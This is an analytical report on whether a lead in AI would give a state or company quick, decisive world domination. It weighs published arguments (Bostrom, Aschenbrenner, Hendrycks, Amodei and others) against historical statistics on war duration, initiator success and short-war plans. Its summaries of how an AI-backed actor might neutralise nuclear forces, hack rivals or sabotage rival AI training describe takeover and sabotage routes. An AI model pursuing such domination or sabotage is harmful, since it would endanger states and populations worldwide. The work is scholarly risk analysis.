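# Would a lead in AI bring quick, decisive victory? The evidence from past wars, conquests and seizures of power

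## What do people claim an AI lead would bring?

An AI lead is how far ahead, in months or years, one developer or state is of its nearest rival in artificial intelligence. Some researchers, company heads and government advisers believe such a lead could matter far more than a lead in any earlier technology. They think the first state or company to build sufficiently advanced AI could overpower all its rivals, and might need only a short head start to do it. This claim matters for policy because anyone who believes it has a reason to race, to keep chips from competitors, or even to attack a competitor's data centres while there is still time. The dispute is partly about computers, but it is also about how states defeat one another, which we can study in the long record of wars, conquests and coups, and in the four years when only the United States had atomic bombs.

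### Bostrom's definition

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this idea a *decisive strategic advantage* in the book *Superintelligence* (2014), and the name is now the usual one. Bostrom says a project has such an advantage when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The book's title refers to AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

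Bostrom's argument depended on how far the best project was ahead of the next best. *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Katja Grace's reading-group post on the relevant chapter, reports that the leading technology projects in his historical examples were a few months to a few years ahead of their followers. Whether such a lead is enough depends on the length of the "takeoff", the climb from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A six-month lead gives little advantage if the climb takes decades, but if it takes weeks, the leader can finish before the runner-up starts. Even a runner-up that has started may have far less capable AI when the leader finishes, because progress speeds up during the climb. Leaked ideas and government seizure of the gains would work against the leader.

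In a reply in the same post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that new technologies usually spread, because an inventor gains more by selling a technology than by hoarding it, and because a small group with a technical edge still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. To outcompete everyone else, a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity. Budgets have since grown, and a project spending $100 billion a year would need a hundredfold jump to reach the same output. That is still enormous, but closer to what believers in a fast takeoff expect. Christiano accepted that very rapid change could bring a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world, but thought such a jump unlikely.

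### The claims since 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, makes the boldest recent version of this claim in the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). Aschenbrenner argues that a country without superintelligence could not compensate with other strengths, as it can when it lags in stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles. Billions of automated scientists and engineers would advance every military technology at once, and might fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. Robot factories would then mass-produce the new technology. Aschenbrenner suggests that a lead of one to three years could give as large a military advantage as the American-led coalition had over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War.

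On this account, nuclear weapons would not protect the side that fell behind. Better sensors would find its submarines and mobile launchers, mouse-sized drones would sabotage them, and the leader's factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. If progress were fast enough, a lead of months might suffice, since the first superintelligences could perhaps shut down a rival's forces by hacking. Aschenbrenner hedges this claim more heavily than the one about a lead of years. A lead of years would leave time to build an arsenal, while with only months the leader would have to rely almost entirely on cyberattacks, limited drone swarms and biological weapons.

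The blogger Scott Alexander discusses a scenario of very fast AI progress in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a post on Astral Codex Ten. He writes that if America were on track to reach superintelligence three months before China, China might have to consider whether to give up or do something dramatic, such as striking American data centres.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) builds a theory of deterrence on that dilemma. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google and Alexandr Wang is an AI entrepreneur. They distinguish two advantages a state could gain. "Subnuclear dominance" would let it subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence stayed in place, for instance with a cyberweapon that could suddenly wreck a country's critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would also upset the nuclear balance and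 leave rivals at the holder's mercy. Only the strategic monopoly meets Bostrom's definition. They suggest that if only one country had superintelligence, its rivals could be as outmatched as the Aztecs were by the conquistadors.

Yet Hendrycks and his co-authors do not expect anyone to achieve such dominance easily. They argue that rivals who saw an attempt coming would sabotage it, by covertly degrading the training of a model or, at the extreme, by physically attacking data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Their paper therefore supports both the view that superintelligence would be decisive and the view that no state is likely to get that far unopposed.

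Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, began with a milder claim. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, quoted in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, describes a coalition of democracies that uses AI to gain "robust military superiority (the stick)" and offers other countries a share in the benefits of AI in return for their support. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, equates this with Bostrom's idea, but the two seem different. A state can be robustly superior to another, as the United States has been to most countries for decades, and still be unable to dictate to it.

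By 2026 the comparisons had become starker. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published that January, Amodei imagines one military controlling a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". If other states had nothing equivalent, he writes, the contest would be "similar to a war between humans and mice". His *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, likens a nation with AI facing one without it to Marines facing medieval swordsmen, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

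Both comparisons are between a side with powerful AI and a side with none, but a country six months behind is not in that position. Amodei argues that the leader's advantage may grow until nobody can catch up, because each generation of AI helps to design the next. He writes that powerful AI might find ways to strike nuclear submarines or deceive the people who operate nuclear weapons, but also that "maybe these things aren't feasible". He concludes that the stakes are too high to rely on nuclear deterrence, which is an argument for precaution and a much weaker claim than a forecast that deterrence will fail.

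In February 2026, OpenAI published a more reserved paper, *AI and International Security*. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior national security leaders and found nobody confident of predicting the outcome. In one limiting case they describe, AI capabilities improve gradually as resources grow, and a state that is behind loses little by waiting. In the other, capabilities jump abruptly, so a small lead could be decisive and the state behind has a much stronger motive to attack first. Such a jump could happen, they suggest, because some military plans contain traps that a defender can detect only by thinking a certain number of moves ahead. Once one side's AI can plan past that depth and the other's cannot, a modest difference in computing power lets that side mount a whole class of operations that the other can't.

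Governments say less about how an AI lead would bring its benefits. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a 2024 recommendation to Congress from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. The commission wanted a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive tasks as well as capable humans. Trump's slogan leaves the prize unspecified, and a country could "win" in this sense by having the richest companies.

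Experts are also divided. Contributors to Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) disagree over whether AGI would fundamentally alter the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive power into more hands. Rendall and colleagues take the danger of a decisive lead seriously, but they report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. Other sceptics expect spies to make any advantage short-lived.

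### When the prize is an assumption

Some formal work assumes a decisive lead. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two states racing to deploy AGI. Let V be the value of the technology, π the probability that it is safe, D the loss from a global catastrophe if it is not, I the investment, and S the share of the value that goes to the follower. The leader's expected payoff is (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the follower's is SπV − (1 − π)D.

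A catastrophe would strike both states whoever caused it, so the catastrophe term, D, is the same in both expressions and cancels when Tan sets the two payoffs equal. Leading beats following once V exceeds I / ((1 − 2S)π), whatever the value of D, so the prospect of a worse catastrophe does not slow the race. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, the state that waits survives, and the cost of war raises the threshold for a first strike. This requires a credible second strike, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with nuclear weapons that survived it. Tan assumes that the loser of an AGI race would have no equivalent.

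The result depends heavily on S, the value of coming second, which Tan puts at about zero, arguing that the first mover would dominate in every domain. If the follower kept a quarter of the prize, the threshold would double. If it kept two fifths, the threshold would be five times as high, and if it kept half, no prize would be large enough to make going first worthwhile. Tan proposes sharing the prize as a remedy. The model shows what rational states would do if second place were worth nothing, but it assumes that premise, for which Tan cites Bostrom.

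### The steps from a lead to domination

In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) call claims of this kind the "dominance doctrine". According to this doctrine, AI that automates AI research first gives the leader an insurmountable lead, the lead then gives it a decisive strategic advantage, and the leader finally uses that advantage to neutralise its opponents. Dividing these stages further makes it easier to see where evidence from the past applies.

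| Step | What has to happen | What past cases can show |
|---|---|---|
| A lead in AI | One side gets ahead and stays ahead | How long earlier technological leads lasted and how rivals caught up |
| Faster research | AI takes over most research, and the leader's progress accelerates | Very little, apart from the last few years of AI-assisted research |
| Better weapons or other means of power | The research yields arms, cyberattacks, wealth or propaganda that rivals cannot match | How often new weapons met an effective counter, and how soon |
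| Production and use | The leader builds enough of them and learns to use them | How long armies took to equip themselves and adapt |
| Defeat of rivals | Rivals surrender or lose the means to resist | How long wars, conquests and coups took, and who won |
| A lasting result | Nobody recovers, copies the technology or breaks away | What became of victories in the years that followed |

Much of the case for treating AI as an exception rests on the claim in the second row. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), argues that AI able to stand in for human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific and technological progress into years or months. No army has fought a rival whose laboratories worked that fast, so past wars cannot refute this claim, though they provide more evidence about the steps that follow.

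An example from Pruet and colleagues shows why those steps matter. Suppose that from 2030 AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress at the old rate, and the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class nuclear submarines would not yet have made its first deployment. These advances could leave the submarines exposed, as believers in a decisive lead would expect, but only after someone had manufactured the sensors, spread them across oceans and connected them to weapons. The submarine programme shows how slowly large military projects move. Several people Pruet and colleagues interviewed saw adoption as the deciding factor. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, compared a military that cannot absorb AI to a guest at a feast whose "jaw is wired shut".

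A chain of six steps can be weak as a whole even if each step looks convincing. If each had an 80 per cent chance of holding, independently of the rest, all six would hold about 26 per cent of the time. But the steps are not independent. An acceleration large enough to produce robot factories would speed up production as well as research, and a loop that keeps widening the lead would help at every later stage. One of the main disagreements between the two sides is how much success at one step makes success at the next more likely.

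### Base rates and reference classes

Suppose a friend plans to open a café and expects to make a profit within a year. Of the last twenty cafés to open in the town, four did. That one in five is a *base rate*, which is how often an outcome has occurred in a defined group of past cases. The group, here the twenty cafés, is the *reference class*. The friend objects that only the six cafés on the high street are a fair comparison, and three of those made a profit within a year. Although the new café is the same, the narrower reference class raises the estimate from one in five to one in two.

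Arguments about AI leads also depend on which past cases are used for comparison. A quick and total victory may look unlikely when compared with all wars between states, but much more likely when compared with a few encounters between very unequal opponents. Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks both call AI unlike earlier technologies, yet each also chooses a precedent, the Gulf War in one case and the conquistadors in the other. Christiano argued that most technologies do not give small groups such an advantage, so anyone who expects it from AI has to show what makes AI unusual.

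### Three tests, and why one victory is not enough

This report compares past cases using three tests. A victory is *quick* if it comes within about 90 days of the first attack. This cutoff is arbitrary, but it allows for a serious campaign while giving the defender little time to rebuild its forces. A victory is *decisive* if the attacker gains its main political aim and the loser has not reversed that result five years later. Its *scope* is whether it settled matters with all of the victor's rivals or with only one.

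The length of an AI lead is separate from the length of any war. A state might use a two-year lead to prepare a ten-day war, or fight a war that outlasts its lead. Some routes to power don't begin with an attack. Amadori and colleagues note that a state with a decisive advantage might stop rival AI programmes by threats alone. Amodei worries that someone could use surveillance and propaganda to take over a country without creating a clear moment when a nuclear response would make sense. In such cases the 90 days have no obvious starting point, so we have to rely on the tests of decisiveness and scope.

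If the leading AI power defeated one rival in six weeks and installed a government that survived, the victory would be quick and decisive but still far from world domination. Other states, some with nuclear weapons, would have seen the new weapons at work. They could disperse their forces, form alliances, and steal or copy the AI behind the victory. The leader would have to either beat these forewarned states too or frighten all of them into submission, and keep preventing new AI projects wherever they appeared. Bostrom's definition requires the capacity to do all of this. Subnuclear dominance doesn't meet that definition, however one-sided the fighting, because a rival that keeps its nuclear deterrent can still refuse to submit.

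Mateusz describes intermediate outcomes. The United States might become strong enough to win an eventual war against a whole opposing bloc but suffer heavy losses, or gain a much better bargaining position but still have to compromise. Mateusz cites Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq as wars in which a far stronger America failed to get the political order it wanted. This is too sweeping for Iraq, where the government that American forces removed in 2003 never returned, but the broader point that strength alone has limits still holds. Mateusz also gives a weaker example, the people of North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal, who have driven off outsiders with Stone Age technology. As Mateusz partly concedes, modern states have little to gain by forcing their way in, so the example is better evidence of their lack of motive than of the limits of their power.

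A company would find it harder than a state to seize power with an AI lead. Amodei notes that AI firms lack a government's legitimacy and infrastructure, and that much of what they would need to build to seize power would be illegal or at least highly suspicious. Grace similarly argued that the United States, already a large fraction of the world, might conceivably have used the atomic bomb to dominate everyone else, but that a small group inside the bomb project would have found this very hard.

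## How long do wars last, and who wins them?

Half of the wars between states since 1823 ended within about four and a half months, but a minority lasted for years, which raises the average to more than thirteen months. Initiators, the states that start the fighting, won a little over half of their wars. But in only about one war in fifteen did the initiator win quickly and the loser's government get overthrown. Nearly all these figures are derived from the Correlates of War project, which American political scientists began in the 1960s, so they depend on the project's rules about what counts as a war.

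### What the project counts as a war

In *Inter-state Wars (Version 4.0)*, Sarkees defines a war between states as sustained combat between organised armed forces that kills at least 1,000 combatants in battle within twelve months. Both sides must be capable of "effective resistance", a condition that separates wars from massacres. A war starts when sustained combat starts and ends when it stops, regardless of the date of any peace treaty. If the fighting declines gradually, the war ends after the last major engagement before deaths fell below the threshold.

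The project also sorts wars by who does most of the fighting. If a state's army collapses and guerrillas take over the resistance, the project counts the war between states as ending that day and a war of another type as beginning. *Steps to War Assignment and Instructions*, a handout for a university course on the causes of war, warns students that the Afghanistan War will therefore appear to have lasted three months in 2001, and dates the end of the Iraq War to 1 May 2003. This method is reasonable for measuring how long it takes to beat another state's army, but poor for measuring how long it takes to achieve the war's aims.

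The list of wars between states leaves out much organised violence. The Correlates of War Project's *COW War Data, 1816–2007* page has separate datasets for civil wars, wars between a state and a non-state opponent abroad, and wars in which no state takes part. The Dupuy Institute's *The Decline of Conventional War* (2023) argues that, for the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, the project recognises only those states that Britain or France recognised. Most colonial conquests in Africa and South Asia are therefore missing from the list, although some were among the most one-sided campaigns of the period.

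The threshold of 1,000 deaths also excludes invasions that succeeded so easily that few soldiers died. The American invasion of Panama in 1989, for example, brought down the government within weeks but does not qualify. The list treats each world war as a single war, so Germany's defeat of France in six weeks in 1940 is part of an entry that runs for almost six years, though the project now offers a companion dataset that splits large wars into pairs of opponents. All three omissions make quick victories look rarer than they were.

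### How long the fighting lasted

In May 2026, when the war between Iran and the United States and Israel was in its eleventh week, the statistics blog post *Durations of wars* (freerangestats.info, 2026) used the project's current list to estimate how long such a war might last. It covers wars that began between 1823 and 2003, which lasted a median of 139 days and a mean of 408. About a third ended within 74 days. The wars ranged in length from four days, for the 1969 "Football War" between El Salvador and Honduras, to more than ten years, for the main phase of the Vietnam War.

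Goldsworthy (2020), in *Initial commit*, put an older version of the list online as part of a small programming project. It covers 79 wars up to 1991, with a median duration of 141 days, close to the newer version's median. Of these wars, 14 ended within 30 days, 29 within 90 days and 58 within a year.

The blogger found no clear tendency for wars to become longer or shorter overall during the two centuries, but very short wars did become more common in the older list. Of the 23 wars that began after 1945, 12 ended within 90 days, against 17 of the 56 before. The numbers are small, and the later period also includes Vietnam and the eight-year war between Iran and Iraq. Attackers did worse after 1945, as the record of who won shows, so quick wars are not the same thing as successful attacks.

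### What to expect once a war has lasted 74 days

The median length of all wars is too low an estimate for a war already under way, because it includes wars that ended sooner. The blogger corrects for this by counting only the wars that lasted longer. By day 74, 33 per cent of past wars had ended, leaving 67 per cent. Half of those had ended by the time 66.5 per cent of all wars were over (33 plus half of 67), which was day 261 on a smoothed curve of past durations. A war that has reached day 74 therefore has a median total length of 261 days, which leaves roughly six more months.

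The same steps give an 80 per cent interval of 95 to 1,752 days, since a tenth of the surviving wars ended by day 95 and nine tenths by day 1,752. A war in its eleventh week therefore had only a one in ten chance of stopping within another three weeks. Counting directly in the older list, without smoothing, gives a median of about 245 days, so the blogger's choice of curve makes little difference to the result. The result still depends on treating the war as a random draw from the list, with nothing known about it except its age.

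Of the 50 wars in the older list that lasted more than 90 days, 21 (42 per cent) lasted more than a year and 13 lasted more than two. An attacker who does not win within 90 days therefore faces a substantial chance of a very long war, which matters for anyone whose lead over a rival is measured in months.

### Do wars end at a constant rate?

In the simplest model of duration, a war is equally likely to end on any day, however long it has already lasted. If the mean duration is m days, the share of wars still running after t days is e^(−t/m), and the median is m × ln 2, or about 0.693m. With a mean of 408 days, the median should be 283 days, but the actual median is less than half of that.

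| Time since the war began | Wars that had ended, 1823–1991 | Constant rate with a mean of 408 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 18% | 7% |
| 90 days | 37% | 20% |
| 365 days | 73% | 59% |
| 5 years | 95% | 99% |

Far more real wars end early than the model predicts, and more last for many years. If wars ended at a constant rate, about one of the 79 would have lasted more than five years, but four did.

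In the older list, the change comes at roughly nine months. Until then, wars ended at a nearly constant rate: 37 per cent of the 79 wars ended in their first 90 days, 32 per cent of those still running ended in the next 90, and 35 per cent of the remainder ended in the 90 after that. Of the 22 wars that reached day 270, only one ended in the following 90 days, and half went on for more than three years. The low figure for that one period could be partly chance, but the pattern suggests that the minority of wars that last beyond about nine months are much harder to stop.

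There are two possible explanations for such a pattern. A long war may make peace harder, because governments that have lost many soldiers want gains that justify the losses. Or there may have been different kinds of war from the start. Suppose that 50 wars are lopsided and half of those still running end every three months, while another 50 are evenly matched and a tenth of those still running end every three months. Each war's chance of ending stays the same over time. Yet 30 per cent of the whole group end in the first three months, and under 14 per cent of the survivors end in the fifth three-month period, because most of the lopsided wars are over by then.

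The political scientists Scott Bennett and Allan Stam tried to separate these explanations in a 1996 statistical study that allowed for differences in strategy, terrain and military strength. According to *Predictions of War Duration* (McRae, 2025), they concluded that how much longer a war will last does not depend on how long it has lasted already. This is compatible with the falling rate in the raw data. A war that has lasted a long time probably has conditions that prolong wars, such as equal armies fighting over mountains, but an observer who already knows those conditions learns little more from the war's age.

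Knowing the conditions still did not make forecasts accurate. McRae recounts that in a 2009 follow-up, Bennett and Stam analysed 78 wars with up to 17 variables, and their best model was wrong by a factor of 3.3 on average. With an error of that size, the forecast for a war that lasted 90 days might be 27 days or nearly 300.

McRae, an engineer, goes further and compares the end of a war to the decay of an atom. He took 295 wars fought between 1480 and 1941 from a list by the scholar Quincy Wright and sorted them by duration into one-year groups. He then fitted a curve and derived a "half-life" of 1.25 years. He concludes that wars end at random and that any model built to predict how long they last will fail.

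McRae's fitted curve does not match the comparison with radioactive decay. If wars ended at a constant rate, as atoms decay, the number ending at time t would be proportional to e^(−t/τ), where τ is a time constant. McRae instead fits (t/τ)e^(−t/τ), with τ equal to 1.8 years. The extra factor is zero at the start, so the curve implies that hardly any wars end straight away and that the rate of ending then rises with time. The Correlates of War data show nearly the opposite. The half-life of 1.25 years comes from the simpler formula, which he did not fit to the durations. Under his fitted curve, half of the wars would still be going after about three years.

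McRae's curve also fits the data poorly. A standard measure of the mismatch comes to 50, where a good fit would give about 17. The one-year groups are also too wide to show anything about quick victory. Nearly three quarters of the wars in the older Correlates of War list would fall into the first group, including both the Six-Day War and the Sino-French War of 1884–85, which lasted more than nine months. Bennett and Stam's large errors are good evidence that the length of a war is hard to predict, and McRae's curve adds little to that evidence.

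### A short war can settle very little

An army can stop fighting after three weeks because it has won, it has lost, or outsiders have imposed a ceasefire. The historian Strachan (2026) observes in *How do wars end* that starting a war is much easier than ending one, and that wars can restart years or decades after they end.

The Correlates of War list includes many short wars that were not decisive. India and Pakistan fought for seven weeks in 1965, to a stalemate, and went to war again six years later. China's invasion of Vietnam in 1979 lasted 22 days and also ended in stalemate, according to the course handout, and the two countries fought a second short war in 1987. Long wars, however, have often been decisive. Chile took almost five years to win the War of the Pacific, which began in 1879, and still holds land it took from Peru and Bolivia.

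The Six-Day War of 1967 is harder to classify. Israel captured the Sinai peninsula from Egypt in less than a week and still held it five years later, so the result counts as lasting on a five-year test. But Egypt was fighting Israel again by 1969, launched a major attack in 1973 and eventually recovered Sinai through a peace treaty. The verdict on Sinai would be the same with a seven-year cutoff but not with a fifteen-year one. Any fixed test will produce some verdicts that depend on the cutoff chosen.

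### How often the initiator wins

The fullest count is in *Is War Rational*, by the political scientists Lindley and Schildkraut, which covers the 79 wars in the older list. It averages the outcomes recorded in two datasets, because coders often disagree about who won. Initiators won 55 per cent of the wars, lost 30 per cent, and drew or reached some other result in the rest. Their success rate fell sharply over time.

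| Period | Wars | Initiator won | Initiator lost | Draw or other result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1815–1900 | 32 | 73% | 20% | 6% |
| 1901–1991 | 47 | 43% | 37% | 20% |
| 1946–1991 only | 23 | 33% | 39% | 28% |

Researchers define the initiator of a war in different ways. The Correlates of War coders choose the side that first attacked in strength. In a related dataset, the initiator is whoever took the first military action of any kind, including a threat or a show of force, which makes Poland the initiator of the Second World War. Lindley and Schildkraut mainly chose the side that wanted to overturn the status quo, then checked their results against the other rules. Under every combination of rules, the initiator's success rate fell after 1900, by between 18 and 30 percentage points. Under the Correlates of War rules alone, it fell from 75 to 53 per cent.

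The decline therefore looks real, but the often repeated figure of one in three since 1945 is uncertain because it is based on seven or eight victories in 23 wars. If we treat those wars as a random sample, which they are not, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 55 per cent.

Older studies found that initiators won more often. Lindley and Schildkraut cite Bruce Bueno de Mesquita's finding that initiators won 42 of 58 wars between 1815 and 1974, or 72 per cent. They also cite a study by Wang and Ray of wars involving great powers since 1495. Initiators won only a little over half of those wars in each of the sixteenth, seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, then 74 per cent in the nineteenth and 67 per cent in the twentieth. That last fall is much smaller than the one in the table. Great powers may be better than other states at choosing or winning their wars. Wang and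 Ray's group may therefore be more suitable for a claim about the United States or China, although it includes many wars that great powers fought against much weaker opponents.

Part of the decline comes from an increase in draws. The Correlates of War coders recorded no drawn war before 1900 and six among the 23 after 1945. The political scientist Page Fortna, whose research Lindley and Schildkraut discuss, studied this increase and asked whether war was becoming a less effective way to settle disputes. She considered that states might be less able to win outright or more able to stop fighting, or that it might be too soon for the coders to tell who had won recent wars. The last possibility would make some of the increase an illusion, but it seems unlikely to explain cases such as Korea, where the front line of 1953 is still the border.

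The falling success rate measures how wars ended, not what leaders expected, so it doesn't support Lindley and Schildkraut's reading of it as a sign that governments increasingly miscalculate. A government that attacks with a well-judged 60 per cent chance of winning will still lose or draw four times in ten. Some governments also attack without expecting to win on the battlefield, as Lindley and Schildkraut accept may have been true of Egypt in 1973.

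### Strength helps, until others join in

These averages mix strong attackers with weak ones, so they may understate the advantage that a large lead in AI would give. Lindley and Schildkraut also compared initiators by strength, using an index that combines population, urban population, steel production, energy use, military spending and number of soldiers. Initiators at least three times as strong as their targets won 62 per cent of their wars, against about half for the rest. Since 1945 these strong initiators have won only 42 per cent.

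The index leaves out the quality of weapons, so it can't directly show what a large technological lead would do. But size alone has been a weaker guarantee of victory than most people would suppose. Initiators who were stronger than their targets, but less than three times as strong, did slightly worse than initiators who were weaker. That difference is probably due to chance, given the small number of cases, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a moderate advantage reliably brings victory.

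The strongest initiators did best when they faced one opponent alone. They won 76 per cent of the wars that had a single state on each side from beginning to end, but only 25 per cent of the eight wars that other states joined after the start. In five of those eight, at least one newcomer sided with the target, and the strong initiator won none of them.

Wars that other states joined also lasted much longer, an average of 831 days compared with 321 for other wars. Part of the difference may arise because long wars give outsiders more time to join, and states may prefer to join when an attacker is already in trouble. Five wars are too few to be sure. But a state trying to dominate all its rivals would give them all a reason to help its first victim, and strong attackers in that position have historically done badly.

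### How often victory was quick and total

The claims about AI concern victories that are both fast and so complete that the loser can no longer resist. No dataset records this combination directly. Estimating how often it occurs means taking the 29 wars in the older list that ended within 90 days and counting those in which the initiator won and the opposing government fell. Five cases are reasonably clear from general history.

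| War | Days | Initiator | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Republic, 1849 | 55 | France and its allies | The Pope returned to power and ruled Rome until 1870 |
| El Salvador, 1876 | 30 | Guatemala | Guatemala's preferred president held office until 1885 |
| Egypt, 1882 | 67 | Britain | British troops stayed for decades |
| Honduras, 1907 | 64 | Nicaragua | The ousted president was back in office in early 1912 |
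| Hungary, 1956 | 23 | Soviet Union | Communist rule continued until 1989 |

These five wars are about 6 per cent of all 79 and 17 per cent of the quick ones. The Honduran case fails the test of decisiveness by a few months, and excluding it leaves four. The current list has 95 wars and adds two more cases, Afghanistan in 2001 and Iraq in 2003. American-led forces removed both governments in under 90 days, and neither was back in power five years later, though the Taliban returned to Kabul after twenty years. If we count both and keep Honduras, the total is seven out of 95, or 7 per cent.

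Three other wars come close to qualifying. Piedmont's war against the Kingdom of the Two Sicilies in 1860–61 ended that kingdom for good but took 97 days. Prussia's main opponent in 1866, Austria, survived, but Prussia annexed Hanover and several smaller German states that had sided with Austria. The older list has the war between Vietnam and Cambodia lasting nearly four years because it includes a long period of border fighting, but the full invasion that overthrew the Khmer Rouge took about two weeks. Adding all three gives ten out of 95. Depending on such choices, the base rate is between roughly 5 and 11 per cent. With so few cases, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 14 per cent once chance is taken into account. Governments also choose which wars to fight, so none of these figures is the probability that an attack picked at random would succeed.

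An attacker can win decisively, by achieving its main aim, without overthrowing the other government. At least seven more quick wars in the older list were arguably decisive in this sense: Piedmont's seizure of most of the Papal States in 1860, Prussia's defeat of Austria in 1866, France's war with Siam in 1893, Saudi Arabia's with Yemen in 1934, China's with India in 1962, Israel's in 1967 and Turkey's in Cyprus in 1974. Together with the four lasting overthrows, they make up about 14 per cent of the 79 wars. This count is rougher than the count of overthrows because it depends on judging what each attacker mainly wanted.

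Prussia's victory over Austria in 1866 is the strongest of these cases for the view that one great power could quickly defeat another. In six weeks of fighting, Prussia permanently pushed Austria out of German affairs. But Prussia limited its demands, and Austria kept its government, its army and nearly all its territory. None of the losers overthrown outright in these cases was a great power or had nuclear weapons. Germany did destroy the government of a great power in six weeks when it defeated France in 1940, but Britain fought on, the Soviet Union and the United States entered the war the following year, and the Allies freed Paris in August 1944.

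## How often do plans for a short war work?

Nobody knows how often short-war plans work, because nobody has compiled a complete list of plans that depend on winning within weeks or a few months. The political scientist John Mearsheimer comes nearest to a count in his 2023 essay *Bound to Lose*. He finds that attackers won eight of eleven fast tank offensives, but only one of the four they launched against an army of roughly equal strength. Similarly, the best-known short-war plans of the past 160 years mostly worked against opponents who were weaker or had no outside help, and mostly failed against equals and against countries that found allies.

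The table compares how ten famous attacks went with what the attackers expected. Planners left a timetable for some of these wars. For the others, we know only that leaders counted on a short campaign, so those entries are approximate.

| Attack | What the attacker expected | Actual length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prussia on Austria, 1866 | One short campaign | 6 weeks | Austria gave up its role in Germany |
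| Germany on France, 1914 | Victory over France about 40 days after mobilising | 4 years 3 months | Germany lost |
| Germany on France, 1940 | Years of fighting | 6 weeks | France surrendered, and the Allies freed it in 1944 |
| Germany on the Soviet Union, 1941 | About 9 to 17 weeks | 3 years 10 months | Germany lost |
| North Korea on South Korea, 1950 | A few weeks | 3 years 1 month | Stalemate near the old border |
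| Israel on Egypt, 1967 | Days | 6 days | Israel beat Egypt, Jordan and Syria |
| India on East Pakistan, 1971 | A few weeks | 13 days | East Pakistan became Bangladesh |
| Iraq on Iran, 1980 | A few weeks | 7 years 11 months | Stalemate |
| Russia on Ukraine, 2022 | 10 days, then occupation | More than 3 years | Russia failed to take Kyiv or replace the government |
| Azerbaijan on Nagorno-Karabakh, 2023 | A very short operation | 1 day | The region's Armenian government dissolved itself |

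The table includes five quick victories and five failures by design, so its totals don't show how often such plans succeed. One of the victories, Germany's over France in 1940, did not come from a plan for a short war.

In the other four victories, no outside power stepped in to defend the country or region under attack. France stayed neutral in 1866. India signed a treaty with the Soviet Union in August 1971 and fought Pakistan in December, when snow in the Himalayan passes made it hard for China to help. Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground on the first morning, and the war ended before any outside power could join. Russian peacekeepers did not intervene when Azerbaijan attacked Nagorno-Karabakh, an Armenian-populated region within its borders. That one-day victory followed a six-week war over the same region in 2020 and a nine-month blockade. We will not know until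 September 2028 whether it passes the five-year test of decisiveness.

North Korea overran most of the South in the summer of 1950 before American-led forces drove it back. Saddam Hussein expected Iran to be too disorganised to resist so soon after its revolution, but the Iraqi invasion rallied Iranians behind their new government.

### Did German planners believe in a short war in 1914?

Germany's plan in 1914 was meant to solve the problem of fighting France and Russia at once, the historian Oliver Stein writes in *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions* (1914-1918-online). In December 1905 Alfred von Schlieffen, then chief of the German General Staff, proposed marching through Belgium and the Netherlands to get around the French border fortresses. German armies would destroy the French army south-west of Paris about forty days after mobilising, then turn east against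 Russia. Nobody worked out the eastern half of the plan.

Schlieffen wrote his plan when Russia was very weak after its defeat by Japan and a revolution. By about 1910 German intelligence saw that Russia was mobilising faster, which undermined one of the plan's main assumptions. In 1914 the hope of a quick victory lasted six weeks. The Germans had too few divisions, exhausted troops and commanders who communicated badly, and they abandoned the offensive at the Battle of the Marne.

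Lancelot Farrar's work, including *The short-war illusion* (1973), popularised the view that leaders in 1914 expected a short war. More recent historians largely reject it. David Morgan-Owen finds no consensus among military or political leaders in any country that the war would be short (*Imagined War*, 1914-1918-online, 2025). Joseph Joffre, the French commander, meant his first attacks to pin down German troops while Russia advanced, and did not expect them to win the war. In August 1914 the British navy was ordering ships that could not enter service before mid-1915.

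Morgan-Owen also cites Stig Förster, who argued that German generals thought a long war quite possible and risked it anyway, partly because their high standing in society depended on their claim to be able to deliver victories. Holger Herwig reached a similar conclusion in *Germany and the short-war illusion* (2002). If they are right, the generals chose a quick offensive because they feared a long war, but were not very confident that it would prevent one.

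Stein's account is more mixed. Helmuth von Moltke the Younger, who succeeded Schlieffen, came to expect a long war. He removed the Netherlands from the invasion route so that a blockaded Germany could import goods through it, and he tried to build up stockpiles. But the Prussian War Ministry blocked the stockpiling because its officials assumed that modern economies were so fragile that whichever side lost the opening battles would give up.

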